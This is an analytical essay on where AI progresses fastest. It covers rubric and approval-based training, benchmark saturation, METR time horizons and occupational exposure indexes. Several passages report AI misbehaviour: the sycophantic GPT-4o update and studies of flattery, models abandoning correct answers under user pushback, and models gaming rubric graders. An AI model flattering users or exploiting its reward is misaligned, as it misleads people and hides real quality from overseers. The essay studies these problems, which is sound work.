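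These findings also make the *RAR^2* results harder to interpret, because its health score is a HealthBench score, and that kind of score rose here while the answers got worse. Removing unstable criteria makes checklist grading more accurate, but it does not stop a model from neglecting an important item to satisfy several trivial ones.

The same training worked much better for writing. Ordinary rubric training raised the small model's score on a writing benchmark from 49.2 to 64.6, and both AI judges, without seeing a rubric, preferred the trained model's writing almost every time. This is probably because an essay's merits add up, so a vivid opening can make up for a dull third paragraph, whereas in medicine one missed emergency ruins an otherwise good answer. Counseling has some of both, but it is much closer to medicine when a client is at risk. If this explanation is right, domains without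 a verifier will improve at different rates, and writing should improve faster than counseling.

Some of the trouble is careless grading. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that judges sometimes gave credit for a criterion even after the researchers had removed the required information from the answer. Correcting one such mistake could switch training from encouraging an answer to discouraging it. Explicit checks for the missing information improved results on medical tasks. Better judges should mostly eliminate such mistakes.

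### Training on users' approval

A company with hundreds of millions of users could skip rubrics and ask them whether they liked the reply. OpenAI tried adding this signal on April 25, 2025, in an update to GPT‑4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

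OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The results on its automatic tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, it is hard to tell how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

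Approval is a risky reward because training can exaggerate a modest preference. Suppose 60% of people prefer a reply that agrees with them. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the agreeing reply a reward 0.41 points higher than the other reply. RLHF usually includes a penalty, with weight *β*, for straying from the original model. The policy that best balances the reward against this penalty multiplies the original odds of agreeing by *e* to the power of 0.41/*β*. If *β* is 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold, so a chatbot that used to agree half the time would now agree 98% of the time, even though 40% of people preferred the other reply. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among those that the reward model scores highly.

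Since the rollback, researchers have measured how common flattery is and how it affects people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than other people did, even when the users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a flattering AI made them less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. According to the study's 2025 preprint, it also increased their trust in the AI. A developer who trained a model on users' approval would therefore mistake this harm for an improvement.

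But flattery has sources other than approval, and approval may not be the main one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training, using three tests. Most of it was already present after the models had learned from ordinary text and example answers, before they trained on human preferences. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. OLMo 3 became more inclined to agree with users' opinions (from 81.8% to 93.5%) in a later stage that included training on verifiable rewards (RLVR), so this kind of training doesn't guarantee that a model won't flatter either.

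This does not rule out OpenAI's thumbs-up reward as a cause of sycophancy, because these models learned from prepared sets of comparisons, whereas ChatGPT's users were rating replies to their own messages. The answer also depends on what counts as sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Models trained only to predict text already leaned toward an answer when the question included someone's claim that it was correct. Dropping a correct answer because the user objected was largely absent from these models but appeared in every version with further training.

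The second habit is more worrying for counseling. A client who insists that everyone would be better off without him is objecting to whatever the chatbot said before, and the chatbot must not give in.

### Could automated researchers build better graders?

Many of these faults are technical problems, which automated researchers are good at solving. They could write rubrics, look for criteria that a model has learned to exploit, and try thousands of ways to combine grades.

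Some evidence supports this view. In Gunjal's experiment, AI-written rubrics worked as well as physicians'. In Mahmoud's, switching to a stronger judge roughly halved the medical model's loss of overall quality, so general progress in AI should improve grading even if no one works on grading itself. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect over-optimization without an outside judge. They measured how closely a model's ordinary answers resembled those it wrote when shown the rubric. This measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the strong judges' scores, so an automated researcher could use it to decide when to stop training.

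It may be possible to improve simulated users in the same way. *AutoSim* (2026) describes a self-improving simulator of people searching for information. The original version wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Rewriting its instructions did not make it behave realistically, even when the rewriting was automated and repeated, but changing the model's internal numbers did. In *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026), experts preferred a new simulator of people seeking emotional support over older simulators in 69.5% of comparisons, although a simulator can be better than older ones and still be unlike a real client.

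But general progress may not be enough here. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably better at imitating users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap for all 24 simulators it tested on coding and writing tasks, and combining pairs of them was only a first step toward closing it. Someone would have to work specifically on making simulated clients realistic, and would need records of real clients for comparison.

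Most of the successes also depended on people at some point. Gunjal's AI-written rubrics scored 35.9% when the AI could see a reference answer and 32.0% when it could not. In *ClinAlign* (2026), rubrics that physicians had edited worked better than AI drafts. *ClinAlign* then drew general principles from the edits, and rubrics based on them did about as well as the physicians' own on the same 7,034 questions. This approach is probably the most promising for automated research, because a limited amount of expert work could guide rubrics for many questions. But the principles are only as good as the experts' shared judgment, and in counseling the experts often disagree.

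Some economists expect that people will always be needed. *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) models human work on rubrics, audits and unusual cases as a stock that wears out as standards and circumstances change, and estimates that maintaining it would take 5% to 7% of all labor in the long run. A mental health rubric does go out of date when, for example, clients start bringing in problems that involve chatbots. But in the model only human labor can replenish the stock, so the result depends on the disputed assumption that AI cannot do this work.

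An automated researcher could notice that a rubric is outdated and draft a new one overnight, but it would still have to wait for clients' outcomes to learn whether the new rubric favors replies that help. It could reuse old records for a while, but a chatbot trained on the new rubric would start writing replies unlike any in them, so someone would have to follow up with real clients again.

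## In what order have benchmarks been saturated?

If AI improves fastest where a machine can check the work, then benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) that have an answer key should have been saturated before those that people grade. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the ceiling that they no longer separate better models from worse ones. This is roughly what happened, but the tests that people grade are mostly newer, and scores on one of them have risen about as fast as scores on the checkable tests.

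### Nine benchmarks

In five well-known benchmarks, a program decides whether the model succeeded. MATH contains competition problems with known answers, and FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level problems. SWE-bench Verified contains real software bugs to fix. In CORE-Bench, an agent has to reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. In OSWorld, an agent has to operate a desktop computer.

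Four other benchmarks need a human or AI judge to score them. In GDPval, professionals compare a model's report, spreadsheet or design with one by a person in the same occupation, without knowing which is which. In the Remote Labor Index, people decide whether a client would accept a model's work on a whole freelance project. In HealthBench, an AI judge applies criteria written by physicians. In MindEval, which Pombal and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model counsels a simulated client and an AI judge rates it from 1 to 6.

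| Benchmark | Work tested | Grader | Best score at launch | Later score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | Answer key | 6.9% (March 2021) | 94.8% (September 2024) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | Program | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Bug fixes | Software tests | 33.2% (August 2024) | 93.9% (April 2026) |
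| CORE-Bench, hardest level | Reproducing papers | Answer key | 21% (September 2024) | 95% (December 2025) |
| OSWorld | Computer use | Program | 12.2% (April 2024) | 90.2% (August 2026) |
| GDPval | Professional deliverables | Professionals | 47.6% (September 2025) | 83.0% (March 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | People | 2.5% (October 2025) | – |
| HealthBench | Health conversations | AI judge, physicians' criteria | 60% (May 2025) | 74.3% (November 2026) |
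| MindEval | Counseling | AI judge | Below 4 out of 6 (November 2025) | – |

The launch scores come from the benchmarks' creators. OpenAI reported the later scores for MATH and GDPval, and Anthropic reported the one for SWE-bench Verified. The FrontierMath score is from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The OSWorld score is from 赵 (2026), *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军*, a Hangzhou news report about a Chinese company's agent. The HealthBench score is for the model trained in *RAR^2*, so the leading companies' models may do better. Two rows have only a launch score, so we can't tell from them how quickly scores rose.

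All five automatically graded benchmarks are at or near saturation, while none of the judged ones was clearly saturated by the dates in the table. But four of the five came out between eight months and four years before the oldest judged benchmark. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the fairest comparison because it came out two months after HealthBench and two months before GDPval. It went from almost entirely unsolved to saturated in 14 months, although its problems are hard even for professional mathematicians.

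The CORE-Bench score also depended on some human judgment. Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, reported that the automatic grader gave Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 78%, which rose to 95% after people corrected cases it had wrongly marked as failures. A few grading errors matter little when models score 21%, but when scores are near the top, such errors may account for most of the remaining failures.

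Scores on the judged benchmarks also differ widely. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, both graded by humans, came out a month apart with best scores of 47.6% and 2.5%. The gap is partly due to the kind of work, since many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects involved video, audio or 3D models, which AI agents handled badly. The scoring method also contributes. GDPval counts how often graders find the model's work at least as good as the professional's, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score a little over 50%. By this measure, models passed the professionals within months of the benchmark's launch.

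### Why raw scores mislead

Percentage points do not show how many of the remaining failures a gain removes, so they are a poor way to compare the speed of progress in two domains. One common remedy is to convert each score *p* to log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. The rise from 90% to 99% therefore adds 2.4 to the log-odds and the rise from 40% to 60% adds only 0.8, even though the second rise is larger in percentage points.

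Applied to the benchmarks whose scores are a share of tasks or comparisons, this gives the following speeds.

| Benchmark | Log-odds gained | Months | Gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 6.6 | 14 | 5.7 |
| CORE-Bench | 4.3 | 15 | 3.4 |
| GDPval | 1.7 | 6 | 3.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3.4 | 20 | 2.1 |
| OSWorld | 4.2 | 28 | 1.8 |
| MATH | 5.5 | 42 | 1.6 |

GDPval, the only one of the six benchmarks with human graders, is level with CORE-Bench and ahead of SWE-bench Verified. This is a problem for the simplest version of the theory, in which the type of grader determines the speed. Practice on checkable tasks may carry over better to spreadsheets and reports than to conversation. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI, which created GDPval and wants to sell models for professional work, had a strong reason to train for this kind of task. The comparison also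 rests on a single six-month period, while most of MATH's 42 months came before reasoning models existed.

The log-odds scale exaggerates small differences near the ceiling. On a test of 42 problems, a model that misses one scores 97.6% and a model that misses two scores 95.2%. The difference in log-odds is 0.7, nearly as much as the rise from 40% to 60%, but it could be due to luck or a mistake in the answer key.

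The software around the model, called the harness, can matter even more. According to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the same OpenAI model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, with a standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. That gap is 6.4 in log-odds, almost as large as FrontierMath's whole 14-month rise. So I trust the table of speeds to distinguish 5.7 from 1.6, but not 2.1 from 1.8.

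### Time horizons in different domains

Time horizons allow a more direct comparison because they put every domain on the same scale. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do.

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 for software and research tasks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended it to other domains by reanalyzing existing benchmarks. It used the formula

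$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* is how strongly length affects difficulty. For software, *β* is about 0.6, which means that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8.

Horizons for software, competition mathematics and science questions were 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for self-driving, which METR measured with data on Tesla's cars, doubled only every 20 months.

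Self-driving improved slowly even though its failures are fairly obvious and people mostly agree on what good driving is. A computer can log when a driver has to take over, but each attempt means driving a real car on a road, so self-driving does badly on Wei's conditions of speed and scale.

The figures for computer use were rough because METR had only overall scores for OSWorld and had to assume that task length affects difficulty as much there as in software. OSWorld was the only benchmark of its kind in the comparison with such short horizons, and METR said it did not know whether domains like computer use would catch up or stagnate.

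### Has computer use caught up?

Agents now score well above the human baseline on OSWorld. People completed 72% of the tasks when the benchmark came out, while an agent built for computer use has scored 90.2%. General models also do well. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports a score of 83.4% for Claude Opus 5.

But computer use could have saturated a benchmark of short tasks while its time horizon stayed as far behind software's as before. Suppose the horizon for computer use was two minutes in March 2025 and doubled every four months, as fast as software's. By August 2026 it would be about 38 minutes, and by METR's formula an agent would then have a 93% chance of completing a two-minute task. If the horizon doubled every seven months instead, the chance would be 81%. Agents' real scores of 83% and 90% fall between these two figures.

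Harder tests suggest that a gap remains. OSWorld 2.0 has much longer tasks, and Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) put the best completion rate at 20.6% in July. Steelman Labs works on a rival approach to computer use, so it has an interest in the claim, but its explanation for the gap is plausible. Older benchmarks mostly had static screens, clean text descriptions of their contents and a small set of possible actions, which made them easier for agents than ordinary software.

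A month later, *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reported 73% for an agent called Sai and 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Steelman Labs counted only tasks that an agent completed in full, but the later figures may include partial credit, in which case the two can't be compared. If the scoring is the same, a rise from 20.6% to 73% in a month would mean that computer use is catching up very quickly.

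Dong's study splits more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and has AI judges check each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this version, lower than on the original. The failures included badly aimed clicks and actions unrelated to the subgoal. In 2024, the OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined to bad clicks.

### How far to trust the horizons

Software horizons have kept growing. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. It said that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, or a doubling every three and a half months. By May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, models had become too capable for the tasks to measure reliably, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

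As a benchmark saturates, the details of the analysis matter more, because when a model fails few of the tasks, the estimate of its time horizon depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake whose correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less.

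The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Comparisons of which domain improves fastest depend on growth rates, so they should be less affected by such errors.

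Equal proportional increases in AI time horizons may not represent equal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

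Fithian's tasks were software tasks. If computer use has a similar flat stretch, its horizon could have risen from 2 minutes to 30 with only a modest improvement in the agents, and its growth would then slow. Two domains with the same doubling time may be improving at quite different rates if one is on the flat stretch and the other is past it.

### Passing tests and doing usable work

In August 2025, METR studied how much automatic tests miss by having an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. One task was to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. The agent could not see the tests the human programmers had written for their own solutions.

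Its code passed all of those tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and found that the projects could accept none of them as delivered.

Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. One had passed despite getting the main function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of the four usable, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for the original programmers to do the tasks from scratch. So the agent's work could have saved time, as long as reading it didn't take too long.

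The study was small, its agent was basic, and both projects had unusually strict standards. The model is also very old now. METR noticed that the agent made decent but incomplete progress on documentation and code quality. It suggested that performance on these softer goals might be improving as fast as performance on the checkable ones, from a lower starting point, but a single test of one model cannot confirm this.

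Newer models still have trouble meeting the standard of finished work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work in November. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is huge. He compared time horizons at 80% reliability, using benchmark scores to estimate what METR's method would give for each model. The estimates were 33 times longer than the horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one inside Google.

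Part of this gap comes from how METR measures human time. It mostly hires skilled contractors who have never seen the project, and they take longer than an employee who knows it well. A task that METR counts as four hours might take that employee one. Some real tasks are also impossible to complete as described, an objection Naam discusses. His benchmark horizons are extrapolated from other scores rather than measured. These points could shrink the gap a good deal, but they probably don't explain the full factor of 33.

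Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-work horizon grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. On the log-odds scale, though, OpenAI's estimated success rates on its researchers' tasks rose between March and October at a rate of 1.8 a year for two- to four-hour tasks and 2.2 a year for four- to eight-hour tasks, compared with 2.1 for SWE-bench Verified. On these figures, AI is much worse at real software and research tasks than at benchmark tasks, but is improving at them about as fast.

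Some evidence also comes from work that needs more judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an *MIT Technology Review* article, one task was to design a new test for AI models. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

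But the models had improved at designing tests. Newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while those from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These labels are hard to convert into a rate of improvement, because the older models could have been just below the bar or far below it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Which kinds of work get a benchmark?

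All of these comparisons depend on which benchmarks exist. Wei expected hard-to-grade benchmarks to struggle to become popular, and cost is one reason. A developer pays only for computing to run a test suite on each new model, whereas GDPval needs professionals for each new round of comparisons. METR points out that companies can train on anything a computer can grade. To avoid overstating what models can do, an automatically graded benchmark therefore needs tasks that are more realistic than the companies' own training tasks.

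The timing of benchmarks also introduces bias. METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. Suppose AI is improving quickly in ten kinds of work and barely at all in ten others. If developers correctly predict which tasks models will soon manage, they will build benchmarks for the first ten, and every chart will show rapid progress. METR's finding that no domain had clearly slower than exponential growth is therefore weaker evidence of broad progress than it sounds.

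Money also affects which domains get benchmarks. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) limited *GDPx* to the domains where they expect AI to earn the most, such as chip design, finance and law, and left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored only 12%, so the benchmark will be useful for measuring progress for a while, but only in the domains they picked. The most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and METR noted in 2025 that the benchmarks it studied barely covered the main skills of either.

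Benchmark makers are beginning to correct for this. In September 2026, the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, from its main index because models had saturated it. The company replaced it with tests closer to office work, including one built around projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. Graders score these tests partly with rubrics and partly by comparing one model's work with another's.

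The drawback of a new benchmark is that it has no history of scores. When Epoch AI studied whether progress had sped up, it found that its main limitation was a shortage of benchmarks covering a wide enough range of models, especially outside programming and mathematics. Properly comparing how fast models progress on the newer tests will take a year or two of scores, and by then the models may have saturated those tests.

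Counseling benchmarks have very little history. MindEval tested 12 models in November 2025, and neither larger models nor reasoning models were reliably better. In mathematics, by contrast, reasoning models greatly raised scores. But MindEval compares models at one moment, not over time, and its simulated clients and AI judge have the usual weaknesses of such methods.

AI counselors could have improved a great deal even though there is no long record of their performance. But the lack of a record can also slow progress, because a company that cannot tell whether its latest model is a better counselor than the last one will struggle to choose between two ways of training it.

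## Which occupations do exposure studies put first?

Studies of task exposure (how far AI could perform or speed up the tasks in an occupation) mostly put clerical and computer work first. They cover nearly every job in the United States, while benchmarks cover only a small part of what people do at work. The studies can include so many jobs because a person or an AI model scores each task from a one-line description, and nobody has to try the work.

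### How researchers build an exposure index

Most researchers start with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. They score every task and average the scores within each occupation. If a job has four equally important tasks that score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, its exposure is 0.5.

The baseline for this work is a set of scores by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, which *Science* published in 2024. Human raters and GPT-4 sorted tasks into three levels:

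- E0: a language model would not halve the time the task takes, or would make the result worse.
- E1: a chatbot alone could at least halve the time with no loss of quality.
- E2: a chatbot alone could not do this, but software built on top of one could.

The usual measure counts an E1 task as 1, an E2 task as 0.5 and an E0 task as 0. By this measure, about 80% of US workers had jobs with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% had jobs with at least half exposed. Occupations that depend on programming and writing scored high, while those that depend on science and critical thinking scored low. A computer can test a program but not an essay, yet chatbots could already save time on both, so the scores don't simply reflect how easily the work can be checked.

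Eloundou and colleagues found that raters often disagreed about how to classify activities like counseling, where a language model could in theory help but rules or customs call for a person's judgment and empathy.

The results depend heavily on the half weight given to E2 tasks. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) recalculated the 2023 scores with other weights. The number of US workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5 rises from 5.5 million if E2 tasks count for nothing to 74.1 million if they count in full. Data can't settle which weight is right, because the choice depends on how much software that nobody has built yet should count toward exposure today.

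Mouchel and colleagues also made a new index, using seven open models that read recent news and research about each task before scoring it. Compared with the old index, scores fell sharply for court reporters (0.96 to 0.21) and general pediatricians (0.48 to 0.05), but rose for paralegals (0.53 to 0.86) and market research analysts (0.50 to 0.89). When E2 gets its usual half weight, 30.1 million workers are above 0.5 in the new index, compared with 36.2 million in the old one. When E2 gets no credit, the new index has the higher count.

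### What people use AI for

Other researchers look at what people already do with AI. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a measure called observed exposure, which counts a task only if the 2023 scores rate it as feasible and enough people use Claude for it at work. Tasks people hand over to Claude get full weight, and tasks they do together with Claude get half.

Computer programmers came first, with 75% of their work covered, and customer service representatives came second. Data entry keyers, who type information from documents into computers, were also in the top ten, at 67%. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, had no coverage. Even in computing and mathematics, Claude covered only 33% of the work, while the 2023 scores imply that AI could speed up 94% of it.

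Programmers may rank first partly because so many Claude users work in computing. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), people in computing and mathematical jobs made up about 30% of respondents to its user survey, similar to their share of Claude use, but they hold only 4% of US jobs. An occupation can also score low because its workers use another product. Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude to authorize drug refills, for example, though a language model could plausibly speed this up.

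Observed exposure is also not an independent check on the 2023 scores. Mouchel and colleagues point out that a task rated E0 in 2023 cannot count as exposed, no matter how often people use Claude for it.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by asking a representative sample of US workers which tasks they use AI for. Exposure scores explained some of the differences in AI use between occupations, but far from all. In most occupations where people used AI, fewer than half of the workers did, so use varied widely even among people doing very similar work.

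Anthropic's June survey also asked roughly 9,700 users how much of their work AI could do now and how much it could do in a year. Answers about the present varied by job, but people in different jobs expected very similar rates of progress, which Anthropic describes as consistent with a "rising tide". This is weak evidence that AI will improve evenly, because respondents were guessing and had only five bands to choose from. The top band was "nearly all", so people who said AI could already do most of their work had little room to predict a rise.

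### An index of what AI could learn

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) introduced the RL Feasibility Index, which, unlike these measures, addresses whether a developer could train AI to do a task. It estimates how feasible it would be to build an RL environment for each of 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations. This is fairly close to *b* in the earlier illustration with two kinds of progress, where *b* is the amount a domain gains from work aimed at it.

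An AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scores the tasks. It first gives a zero to any task that needs a human body or a robot, which removes 43.9% of tasks. It then scores each remaining task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, where 10 is the most favorable for training. It takes the occupation into account, because drafting a letter is more routine for a legal secretary than for a chief executive.

The table gives invented scores for two tasks: calculating a month's pay for hourly staff from their time sheets, and counseling a man over text chat who has slept badly since his divorce.

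| Dimension | Payroll task | Counseling task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification: can a program check the result? | 9 | 2 |
| Simulation: is the setting cheap to copy on a computer? | 9 | 4 |
| Information: are the relevant facts available in digital form? | 8 | 4 |
| Variety: are the cases much alike? | 8 | 2 |
| Decisions: are there few steps that depend on earlier ones? | 7 | 2 |
| Feedback: is it quick and specific? | 9 | 3 |
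| Tools: can software do the task without clicking through screens? | 7 | 8 |
| Output: is there a finished product to grade? | 8 | 2 |
| **Mean** | **8.1** | **3.4** |

The mean of the eight scores becomes a number from 0 to 100:

$$\text{RL feasibility} = 100 \times \frac{\text{mean score} - 1}{9}$$

The payroll task scores 79 and the counseling task 26, based on unrounded means of 8.125 and 3.375. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, with more important tasks counting more.

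Data entry keyers come first (76.1), followed by proofreaders (75.5), payroll and timekeeping clerks (75.2) and order clerks (74.3). Travel agents and tax preparers are also in the top ten. Among broad groups, computing and mathematical occupations have the highest average (56.1), ahead of office and administrative support (53.2) and business and finance (50.4). Construction has the lowest (7.6).

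The occupations where AI could practice most easily are mostly clerical, and only one of the top ten, data warehousing specialist, is a computing job. This makes sense because a wrong total on a payslip is as easy to detect as a bug, and payroll cases resemble each other more than programming projects do. Data entry keyers also rank high on the measures of use. When Anthropic weighted tasks by how often Claude succeeds at them in January 2026, it again found that Claude could do a large part of their work.

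Across all 894 occupations, the new index has a correlation of 0.91 with the older index's 2023 scores by GPT-4. Much of this agreement comes from both indexes giving physical work low scores. Among tasks that pass the physical gate, the correlation is only 0.38, and with the scores by human raters it is slightly negative (−0.10). For desk work, then, where a chatbot can save time is a poor guide to where this index rates training as likely to work well.

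Physicists, biochemists, editors and writers are more exposed to language models than most occupations with digital tasks but less suited to reinforcement learning. AI can save them time, but the results are hard to check automatically. The reinforcement learning score for writers may be too low, because training with rubrics has already improved AI writing considerably.

Air traffic controllers, power plant operators and railroad conductors show the opposite pattern. They work little with text, so the 2023 scores are low, but instruments report the results of their decisions at once and a computer can simulate much of the setting. (Whether anyone would let an AI run a nuclear reactor is a separate matter.)

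### Why do counselors score above the median?

Mental health counselors, marriage and family therapists, and substance abuse counselors also score higher than expected. They are 5 to 7 points above the median occupation, which scores 28.9, even though the description of the verification dimension gives psychotherapy outcomes as its example of work that is hard to verify.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink mention this result without explaining it. Counseling may be easier for AI to learn than people think, the zeros for physical tasks may lower the other occupations' scores, or the index may give too little weight to verification.

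The tasks that score zero probably explain most of counselors' ranking. Digital tasks, which pass the gate, score 52 on average, but 44% of all tasks score zero, which lowers the overall average to 29. Counselors do most of their work by talking and writing. If all their tasks pass the gate and score 35 on average, counselors rank above the median occupation, even though their tasks score 17 points lower on suitability for training than the average digital task.

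When the researchers left out physical tasks, the median occupation's score rose from 28.9 to 56.4. Counselors' scores would stay above the new median only if at least 36% to 40% of their work had been left out as physical, which seems unlikely for a job that people can do by video call.

Averaging over tasks also hides the difference between counseling and paperwork. Suppose records and treatment plans make up a quarter of a counselor's work and score 60, while sessions with clients make up the rest and score 26, like the invented session above. The occupation then scores about 35, which is in the range the researchers found. Counseling can therefore get this score even if the sessions are very hard to train AI for.

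Verification makes up only one-eighth of a task's score, so a change of one point on that dimension changes the total by 1.4. In the invented session, taking place in a chat window contributes 9.7 of the 26 points, seven times as much as verification does. A task that scored 10 on each of the other seven dimensions and 1 on verification would get 87.5, well above data entry keyers, although nobody could tell whether an attempt had succeeded.

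The researchers defend equal weights by arguing that a task that can be verified but not simulated is no better for training than one that can be simulated but not verified. This is a reasonable argument for treating the two dimensions alike, but it also suggests that both tasks should score near zero, and averaging gives each of them 87.5 if it scores perfectly on every other dimension. The researchers even call simulation a prerequisite for practical training. The scoring model must also name each task's "binding constraint", the dimension it predicts will score lowest, but the researchers use this only to check that the model's reasoning is consistent.

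Other rules would widen the gap between the two invented tasks:

| Rule | Payroll task | Counseling task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all eight dimensions | 79 | 26 |
| Verification counts for half | 83 | 20 |
| Weakest dimension only | 67 | 11 |

The payroll task scores three times as high as the counseling task under the published rule, and six times as high if only the weakest dimension counts. If automated researchers built much better simulated clients, raising the counseling task's simulation score from 4 to 9, its average-based score would rise from 26 to 33. Its weakest-dimension score would stay at 11, because there would still be no good way to tell whether the counseling helped the client.

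The weakest-dimension rule penalizes an awkward computer interface as heavily as a missing verifier, although engineers can usually fix the interface. It also makes one misjudged score decisive, so a one-point error can move the result by 11 points.

Changing the weights would probably affect counselors' rank less than removing the physical tasks would. The eight dimensions mostly rise and fall together, with one common component accounting for 69% of their variation, so a task that is hard to verify usually scores badly on several other dimensions too. A comparison between a counseling product and a coding product makes more sense on digital tasks alone, where counselors very likely fall below the median.

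### How much the scores depend on the rater

AI models now do most of the scoring, and their scores can differ widely. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) gave three leading models the 2023 rules and the same tasks. Average exposure was 3.6 times as high with one model as with another, and agreement on labels was as low as 57%. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that GPT-4 rated economists 10% exposed, GPT-5 just over 50% and Claude 80%.

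This can change what a study concludes about jobs. When Yin and colleagues estimated the effect of exposure on employment in US counties, one model's scores gave a statistically significant fall and another's gave a small rise that could have been chance. They recommend that researchers report results from several models. They also consider the method circular, since the technology that researchers want to study is doing the measuring, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*

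The RL Feasibility Index seems much more stable. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the scoring with two other models, and the occupation scores correlated at about 0.97. But correlations don't measure differences in level, and one of the models gave higher scores overall (an average of 33 instead of 29). The physical gate also makes agreement easier, because any model can tell that a dishwasher's job is physical.

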